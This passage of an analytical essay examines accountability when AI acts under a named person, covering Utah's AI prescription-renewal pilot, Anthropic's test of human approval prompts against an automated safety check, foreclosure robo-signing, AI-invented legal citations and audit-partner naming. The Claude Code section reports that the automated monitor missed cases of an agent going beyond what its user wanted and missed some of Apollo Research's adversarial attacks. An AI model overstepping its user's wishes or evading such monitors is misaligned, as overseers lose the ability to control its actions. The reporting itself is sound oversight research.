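- The Division won't enforce some telehealth rules. For example, the AI doesn't have to provide patients with their medical records.
- The Division won't discipline a provider who works for Doctronic solely for being the "named prescriber". The provider must be relying on the AI and must not deal directly with the patient or another provider.

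The last waiver is needed because a physician's name still goes on the prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", so the physician named in the record may never have seen the request.

The same FAQ describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce them. The waiver may also reward inattention, because its wording protects a physician who does nothing about a doubtful renewal but could leave one who phones the patient unprotected.

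### How the AI handles a request

The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also includes contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug or change a treatment plan.

1. The patient creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity to a NIST standard.
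2. She photographs an old prescription label or her pill bottle. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription.
4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

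The AI system must refer a case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, or signs that the drug may be causing a complication. It must also refer cases that fall outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

### How many renewals physicians review

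The signed agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Can the physician stop a wrong renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal | Yes |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | Only if the review comes before the patient gets the drug |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Rarely |

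Other accounts give different numbers. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary from January, reported 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported a 10% sample for phase two.

The office has since changed the first threshold. According to its FAQ, each medication group now needs 250 prescriptions before it can leave phase one, and the office must approve the move. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if those are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Under the original rule, 250 patients with high blood pressure could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

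Even 250 reviews without a dangerous error would be limited evidence. If the AI made such an error once in every 500 renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%.

Sampling in phase three can also miss a repeated fault. Suppose the same fault affects ten renewals in a month and reviewers choose cases at random. The chance that they see at least one of the ten is:

- with a 5% sample: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%
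- with a 10% sample: 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65%

### The 99.2% figure and the pilot's own results

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

This is weak evidence about renewals, because an urgent-care clinician diagnoses a patient's current problem, while a renewal depends on what has changed since somebody last prescribed the drug.

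Fierce Healthcare reported more relevant figures from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians supported renewal in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is skewed in the AI's favour, because a second physician could overturn a reviewer's objection but, by Fierce Healthcare's account, didn't recheck approvals. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, the office reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and said it had started an independent evaluation.

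Reviewers considered 31% of the AI's clinical referrals overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier reviews would have covered a different version of the system.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when a user deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

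### Who would answer for a wrong renewal

Suppose in phase three the AI renews a blood thinner for a patient who has just started taking ibuprofen, which raises her risk of bleeding. The AI misses the ibuprofen, no physician sees the case, and she ends up in hospital.

The record would pass the first of the four tests for linking an act to a person, because it names a physician. It is less certain to pass the second, because the physician may have agreed to a protocol covering thousands of renewals, or only to the use of their name. It would probably pass the third, because the agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point. It fails the fourth, because the physician didn't know about this renewal and had no opportunity to refuse it, and an engineer in that position could not claim responsible charge.

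Several other commitments have to make up for the lack of a professional's judgement. Doctronic accepts full responsibility for monitoring and operating the system, and injured patients keep their right to sue. The company also promises to cover claims against the state agencies, but this gives patients no additional protection.

The signed agreement has no insurance clause and requires only that Doctronic have adequate financial resources, but the FAQ requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. Such a policy could pay for a patient's injury even if the company had little money, while self-insurance is limited to the company's own funds.

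The state's role is to supervise. Doctronic must report monthly on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often physicians agree with the AI. It must also report any harm it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its waivers.

The patient would most likely sue Doctronic. She might also sue the named physician, because the state waived only its own enforcement, not her rights. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, told the same outlet that courts "have not worked that out, mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The state's slides list Mello among its healthcare AI advisers. A judge might have to decide whether to hold the software to a physician's standard of care, and whether a physician is negligent simply for lending their name to prescriptions they haven't seen.

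### The dispute over the pilot

The American Medical Association objected within days of the launch. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk and that medicine involves accountability as well as finding an answer.

According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford Law School's summary of a March article in *JAMA Health Forum*, evidence from before the launch was limited and Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system.

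On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, since a patient may need a different dose or may have started another drug that interacts with the one being refilled.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory. The physicians' approval of every renewal was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases.

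The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May discusses one of the critics' main concerns, that the AI doesn't have the patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidneys have weakened since. The memorandum concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, the area the pilot covers.

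The office nevertheless decided not to require the full record. It argued that ordinary renewals often get little individual review either, and that a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. It also cited an estimate that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude people who most need the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note why any patient declines.

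The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison with ordinary practice has limits. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine her. The memorandum also defends the drug list on the grounds that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it recommends laboratory checks for several listed drugs, including blood thinners.

The office's changes to the terms of service mattered more for accountability. Doctronic's terms stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The FAQ now describes a contractual ban on broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm. Without that change, Doctronic could have tried to use its terms to avoid the responsibility it had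 accepted in its agreement with the state.

Physicians continued to object. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. In July, the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that officials had in effect told the board it had no say (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Physicians were still reviewing every order, though Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which some experts believe should regulate the system.

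The state and the board now have a joint working group on AI. Besides raising the phase-one threshold, the office has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

### From renewals to new treatment

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. The office must decide on any continuation, and the FAQ doesn't record a decision. The state has also approved refill pilots by Legion Health and August AI, and two pilots that go beyond refills. Nolla Health's system can diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, and Expect Fitness's can assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment.

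Mello had warned that approving one narrow use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Utah's move from renewals to diagnosis within a year fits that warning, though the newer rules are stricter in some respects. In Nolla's first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases. Doctronic's signed agreement lists agreement rates as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

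Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Hooper Lundy expects that disputes like Utah's could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

### What an insured company can and cannot replace

Utah's pilot shows how the law can make an organisation answer for an act that no individual examined. The patient with the blood thinner can claim against Doctronic without first proving which physician, programmer or reviewer made the mistake, and an insurer may be able to pay her. She would still have to persuade a court that the company was legally at fault.

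She loses a physician who might have noticed the ibuprofen. She may also lose a check-up, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in. Insurance can compensate her for an injury but can't prevent it, as a careful refusal would have.

The regulator gains a view of the whole system. If an error keeps recurring, the regulator can change the rules for every patient at once, as it did when it removed flecainide, whereas disciplining one physician would have changed only that physician's prescribing. But the regulator depends heavily on the company's own reports and can no longer threaten to discipline a named prescriber. Its strongest sanction, ending the pilot, would also cut off patients who rely on the service.

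Utah could recover some of what it gave up by requiring a named medical director to sign the protocol, instead of putting a physician's name on renewals nobody has read. The director could know the rules, follow the error rates and have the power to stop the system, and so could truthfully answer for those decisions, provided the state didn't waive discipline for the director too.

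## Whether signatories check what they sign

If Utah's pilot reaches its last phase, most renewals will go out under the name of a physician who never saw them. Even someone who sees every action and could refuse it may approve it without looking closely.

### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands that delete files or publish private data. By default, it used to ask for permission before running them. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts on several paid plans with "auto mode", in which an AI model checks actions and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment comparing this automated check with human approval.

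Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

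| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the automated check did alone.

Testers also got worse as they went on. Even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. They may have been tired, or dozens of harmless prompts may have led them to expect another harmless one. The figures can't separate these explanations.

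#### What users do in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans, but plans may also give them more to disagree with. A user might reject a plan because she wants a different feature, but she would have little reason to reject a request to run the tests.

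Many users had also stopped answering prompts. As of June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had created rules that let practically any command run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A log of such a session could name the user even though she had approved none of the individual commands.

#### How far the result applies

Anthropic designed the comparison and was justifying a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and they had no licence or legal liability at stake. An engineer with both at stake might check a beam much more carefully than a tester checks a command, so 13.6% is not an estimate of how often engineers catch errors.

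Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and because a model rather than a person graded the harm.

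### Robo-signing in the US foreclosure crisis

Bank employees signed huge numbers of foreclosure affidavits without reading them, a practice known as robo-signing. They did this even though an affidavit is a sworn statement and they could face legal consequences for signing a false one.

The inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG) reviewed the five largest servicers of federally insured mortgages, the companies that collect loan payments and handle foreclosure if the borrower stops paying. According to HUD OIG's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), an employee generally swore that the lender owned or held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. The employee also usually affirmed that they had personally reviewed the borrower's account and knew the amount due.

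Courts relied heavily on these statements. In the 23 states and other jurisdictions where foreclosure goes through a court, judges routinely decided cases on the documents, without a trial. If the signer hadn't checked the account, there might be no later check.

#### Less than a minute per affidavit

The team leader of Ally Financial's foreclosure department testified under oath that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. HUD OIG's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) gives these figures from depositions in December 2009 and June 2010. In a month of 160 working hours, 10,000 affidavits leave:

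- 160 × 60 × 60 = 576,000 seconds
- 576,000 / 10,000 = 57.6 seconds for each affidavit

That assumes he did nothing else all month. He admitted that he routinely signed without looking at the supporting documents.

At Wells Fargo, some employees signed up to 600 documents a day, according to HUD OIG's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The bank gave some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation", which came with no duty or power except to sign. One had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

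The ten most active signers at Bank of America each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents in two years. HUD OIG's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that employees signed documents during unrelated meetings and that one signed stacks of paper 12 to 18 inches high. A manager recalled being told that someone had already verified the information and that she only had to find the "Sign Here" sticker. Many employees said they relied on a system to ensure the documents were accurate, but none could effectively describe it. Quality control staff focused on whether the name stamps were straight and legible.

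#### Managers knew, and shortened the deadline

Wells Fargo's signers and midlevel managers told HUD OIG that management knew nobody was reading the affidavits. Several employees had objected to swearing that they had checked facts when they hadn't, and signers had reported that they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008, management responded by cutting the processing time from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Employees received documents at 9:00 and had to sign them by noon, often more than 100 in a morning. The email announcing this encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes a day, which for 100 affidavits is 18 seconds each.

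One midlevel manager tried to prove that her department needed more people. She and her staff began a two-week trial of reading and verifying affidavits before signing them. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers found out about her "unauthorized study" and told her to go back to signing without reading.

Her staff could in principle refuse to sign, but the bank wouldn't give them time to find out whether they should. Even an expert would not have had time to check before signing.

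#### The notaries were not there

Notaries might have slowed the process down by watching each person swear to an affidavit, but the new timetable separated them from the signers. Wells Fargo delivered the signed documents to its notaries by 12:30 and wanted them back by 14:00. Notaries there handled up to 1,000 documents a day. Some admitted lending out their stamps or notarising documents that nobody had signed yet.

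A Bank of America notary reported a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour, which allowed at most 48 seconds for each and counted in his evaluation. Another notary notarised her own signature on two documents. The notaries were also employees of the banks whose documents they certified.

#### Were the affidavits wrong?

A signer made a false statement if she swore to personal knowledge she didn't have, even if the borrower owed the money. Ally announced in October 2010 that it had found no evidence of inappropriate foreclosures.

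However, the few figures that HUD OIG could check were unreliable. It reviewed seven Bank of America affidavits and found errors in the daily interest calculations. JPMorgan Chase could document the amount owed for only four of 36 affidavits, and three of those four were inaccurate. These samples are too small to give an error rate for the industry. The banks also restricted interviews and withheld records, so HUD OIG's findings are better evidence of what the practice was than of how many documents it affected.

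#### What the settlements required

In February 2012, the US Department of Justice and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five servicers. Besides money, it set rules for signing:

- Signers must personally know that what they swear to is accurate and complete.
- They must review reliable evidence that the borrower has defaulted and that the servicer has the right to foreclose.
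- Servicers must train and supervise signers, and set standards for their qualifications.
- Servicers must keep records of every document that each of their notaries notarises.
- Servicers must not pay incentives, including volume-based ones, that encourage undue haste.

The first rule largely repeats what signatories had already promised in the affidavits. The ban on incentives is more likely to change how people sign, because it addresses a reason they don't read the documents. But none of the rules HUD OIG lists limits how many documents a person may sign in a day.

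### Lawyers who file invented cases

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. He wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

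The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of similar cases from around the world, which contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It doesn't include fake citations that no court noticed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

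Most cases involve people without a lawyer. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October. Of 1,492, lawyers were involved in 587, and the number grew quickly:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

#### The sanctions

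Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction. Where courts ordered a lawyer or client to pay, the median was $3,000 and the largest amount was $110,204. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Other recent sanctions include:

- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.
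- A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
- A New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. This comes from Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

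A signature can fail as a check when the signatory receives the document too late to review it properly, as a Delaware case shows. A judge found three lawyers at fault for AI-invented authorities in a brief and fined two of them $3,000 each. The third, the local counsel, was not fined. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

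#### What the count can tell us

Anyone can look up in about a minute whether a case exists, so a fake citation in a signed brief is strong evidence that the lawyer didn't do even the easiest check. But nobody knows how many lawyers use AI and check its work properly, so Charlotin's database can't show how often lawyers fail to do so. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

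The number of cases is also falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, not to more careful lawyers. The recent figures may still rise as he finds more decisions.

Better models may make the remaining errors harder to catch. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Such mistakes look like ordinary legal writing, and a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss them.

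Some courts want a more specific promise. One state's rules now require filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for AI but rejected it. A specific promise may remind lawyers what to check, but they can sign it without reading it just as easily as the general one.

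### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argued that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision needs. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, actions and results faster than its user can read them. She falls back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.
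2. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice at it and slowly loses the skill to recognise a mistake.
3. She also loses track of what the agent is doing, so she is badly prepared to step in when something serious goes wrong.
4. If the agent's developer treats her approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make her still less likely to look closely.

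The second and third steps apply the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 idea of the "irony of automation". The better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator must still take over in the cases the machine can't handle.

After five years of letting an agent size her beams, the engineer might no longer notice that a section modulus of 10 cubic inches looks low for a loaded 16-foot span. She could still do the two-line calculation, but nothing would prompt her to.

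The position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about chatbots or older kinds of automation. It supports the first step better than the last, which it presents as a potential risk. Anthropic's experiment also fits the first step, but it measured a decline within single sessions, so it can't show whether people lose skill over months. Robo-signing had a simpler cause, because many signers never had the skill to check what they signed and their employers gave them no time to do so.

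One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. That difference is real, but it shows only that this may be harder to learn, not that people can't learn it.

According to the paper, better explanations and logs would help but would not solve the problem, because users rarely read explanations in detail and may trust a system more merely because it offers one. A firm's log could explain every beam choice perfectly, and the engineer might still not read it.

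### Which remedies work?

#### Fewer and larger approvals

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a meaningful piece of work and show all the changes together, instead of asking about every command, so that a reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, which is encouraging for this approach.

Anthropic's data can't show whether people would catch a dangerous command in a plan, because Anthropic planted such commands only in single prompts. A plan also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do later, though developers sometimes treat it as if it did. Batches that get too large bring back the problem they were supposed to solve, as the 18-inch stacks at Bank of America did.

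#### Limits on volume

A limit on how many documents one person can sign makes sense wherever a proper check takes a known minimum time. If checking a foreclosure affidavit takes ten minutes, one person can handle 960 in a 160-hour month, and 10,000 a month would take at least eleven people. A signing service could enforce such a limit automatically, because it already records when each person signs.

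The Wells Fargo manager's short study is the closest thing to a test. It showed that her staff couldn't both read the affidavits and keep up, but it didn't measure how many errors they found when they did read. Anthropic's results suggest that limits alone won't be enough, and neither will the breaks and job rotation that Mitchell and colleagues propose. Stopping testers before 50 prompts would have avoided their worst performance, but they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

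#### Planted errors

An employer can plant known mistakes in the work and see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind, so the method can measure attention. The experiment didn't address whether regularly planting errors makes people more attentive.

A few planted errors can already separate good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of errors and another catches 13.6%, like the testers, and each faces three planted errors. The chance of missing all three is:

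- for the good reviewer: 0.1³ = 0.1%
- for the poor reviewer: 0.864³ ≈ 64%

Missing three planted errors in a row is a good reason to give a reviewer a break or more training, though a single miss proves little. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The employer also needs a reliable way to remove them. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, but a firm that plants an undersized beam in a drawing must make sure no agent can file that sheet.

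Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data in performance reviews. People might then focus on catching planted errors instead of real ones.

#### Automated checks before the human

This is the only one of the four remedies that Anthropic compared directly with human review, and it did far better. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of an earlier version, reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

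The outside testing firm Apollo Research later attacked the system with artificial examples. Anthropic improved the system in response, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Adding the testers to the automated check stopped only six more commands, but the testers had to answer every prompt. Someone who sees only the few cases that software can't settle might do much better, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. The danger is that people may trust the earlier check too much. Bank of America's signers stopped looking because they believed a system had already verified the figures, so any check that runs first should make clear what it has not covered.

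Software can match the citations in a legal brief against more than 18 million in a public database and flag those it can't find. The lawyer then has to read the cases it finds and decide whether they support the argument. Software could also have stopped the upload of drawings e09a by comparing their hash with the one the engineer had signed, without asking her anything. It could have recalculated every beam from the stated loads too. She could then have spent her half hour checking whether those loads were right and whether the frame lacked a brace.

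## Whether naming a person changes conduct and who takes the blame

A signature is supposed to make people more careful before anything goes wrong. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that people can be trusted with authority partly because they know they could lose authority later if they misuse it. An AI agent has no career or licence to lose, so this pressure has to fall on the people and organisations around it.

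The best evidence on whether naming people makes them more careful comes from company audits. Several countries started naming the responsible auditor on a known date, so researchers can compare audits from before and after the change.

### Signing the report or being named on a form

An accounting firm audits a public company's accounts and issues a report on them. One partner leads the work. In 2006 the European Union told its member states to require that partner to sign the report, and the UK, then a member, introduced the rule.

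In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) considered the same requirement in 2009. It suggested that signing would itself increase a partner's sense of accountability. Accounting firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect. They also warned that partners who feared personal liability would order unnecessary checks and raise the cost of audits.

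The PCAOB adopted a compromise, Rule 3211. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner on a separate document, Form AP, but the partner still signs the audit report in the firm's name. Firms file the form on the PCAOB's website within 35 days after the report first appears in a filing with the securities regulator.

### Did audits get better?

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. A common one is abnormal accruals, which are unusually large entries that depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers won't pay. They can suggest that a company has manipulated its profits.

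#### The UK signature

Carcello and Li (2013) compared UK audits in the year before the signature rule with those in the year after. Dao, Xu and Liu (2019) summarise the results in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. Abnormal accruals fell, and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold (meeting one can be a sign of managed profits). Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts, and reported earnings became more informative. Audit fees also rose.

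#### The US form

Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied companies whose audit reports came out in the first five months of the US rule. Compared with the previous year, several measures of quality had improved. But audits might have improved that year anyway, so they subtracted the change at companies that the rule had not affected in the same way:

- estimated effect = change at newly named companies − change at comparison companies

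Suppose errors fall by 5% at companies whose partner is newly named and by 4% at the others. Only the difference, one percentage point, is then attributed to the rule.

The study's two main comparison groups were companies that had already disclosed their audit partner at the annual shareholder meeting and companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. A further test used UK companies.

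After this correction, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant change. The exception was that companies reported bad news in their earnings faster relative to good news. This could easily be chance, because if nine independent tests each had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had disclosed early, but not relative to those that had just missed the rule.

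The study doesn't prove that naming had no effect. On the eight measures, Cunningham and colleagues could rule out effects larger than a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much companies normally differ), but a smaller improvement could still matter across thousands of audits. The study also covers only the first year, when a partner's public record was too short for investors to learn much from it.

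#### A longer look at the US rule

John and Liu (2021), in *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?*, extended the comparison to three years before and after the rule. In the US data alone, audit fees rose. They also made up a larger share of the audit firm's income from the client, which John and Liu take as a sign of independence. Companies corrected past accounts more often in the short term, possibly because auditors were finding more old mistakes or because there were more to find.

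When John and Liu added UK companies as a comparison group, they could no longer reject the possibility that the rule had no effect. They still conclude that it probably improved audits, but their comparison doesn't support that conclusion well.

Dao and colleagues found better audits at US companies that disclosed their audit partner's name. But the data came from 2013 to 2016, when disclosure was voluntary, and companies with good auditors may have been more willing to name them.

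### Why the UK and US results differ

One explanation is that signing a report affects a partner more than being named on a form. The Council of Institutional Investors, an investors' group, argued this when the PCAOB chose the form. However, Dao and colleagues cite a study of the Netherlands in which a signature requirement made no difference to audit quality, so signing alone can't be enough.

American partners may also have had less room to improve. They already faced more lawsuits than partners elsewhere and close supervision by the PCAOB, so publishing their names may have added little pressure.

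The US rule also looked successful until Cunningham and colleagues subtracted the change at other companies. UK and US results may therefore differ partly because the studies used different comparisons.

*The effect of an auditor identity disclosure requirement on audit quality* (2019) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of disclosure from the added effect of a signature. In another experiment, cited by Dao and colleagues, partners made more aggressive judgements about write-downs (reductions in the recorded value of assets) when either disclosure or a signature was required. In accounting, "aggressive" generally means less cautious, so naming might have the opposite of its intended effect.

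### How far audits resemble supervising agents

An audit partner leads a trained team and can refuse to approve the accounts. Her firm knows who she is whether or not the public does. Many people who approve agents' actions have much less time and expertise, and sometimes nobody in the organisation knows who is in charge of an agent.

Naming a responsible person could be more useful for agents than for audits. Publishing an audit partner's name adds a little to a system that is already strong, but an agent's owner may have had no reason to watch it before being named. Naming can only motivate people who can check the work, though. Many bank employees who signed foreclosure affidavits had no time to read them, even though their names were on every one.

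The audit studies therefore give little reason to expect that a name on a form will make people much more careful. They don't weaken the other argument for naming someone, that investigators need to know whom to question.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person can also expose her to blame without making the system safer. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it.

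#### Sixteen workers who used workplace AI

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems at work. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management roles or under systems that scheduled their work. The position of the AI differed between the three groups:

| Field | What the AI did | What the worker had to do |
|---|---|---|
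| Healthcare | Suggested or flagged something | Decide, and answer for the decision |
| Finance | Approved or refused a loan | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Management | Set the schedule or the default choice | Follow it, or justify not following it |

The finance workers most closely matched Elish's description. Lee and colleagues call them "explainers-of-record" because they had to answer for decisions they hadn't made. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused. He could only say, "I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two others recalled customers whose bankruptcies followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

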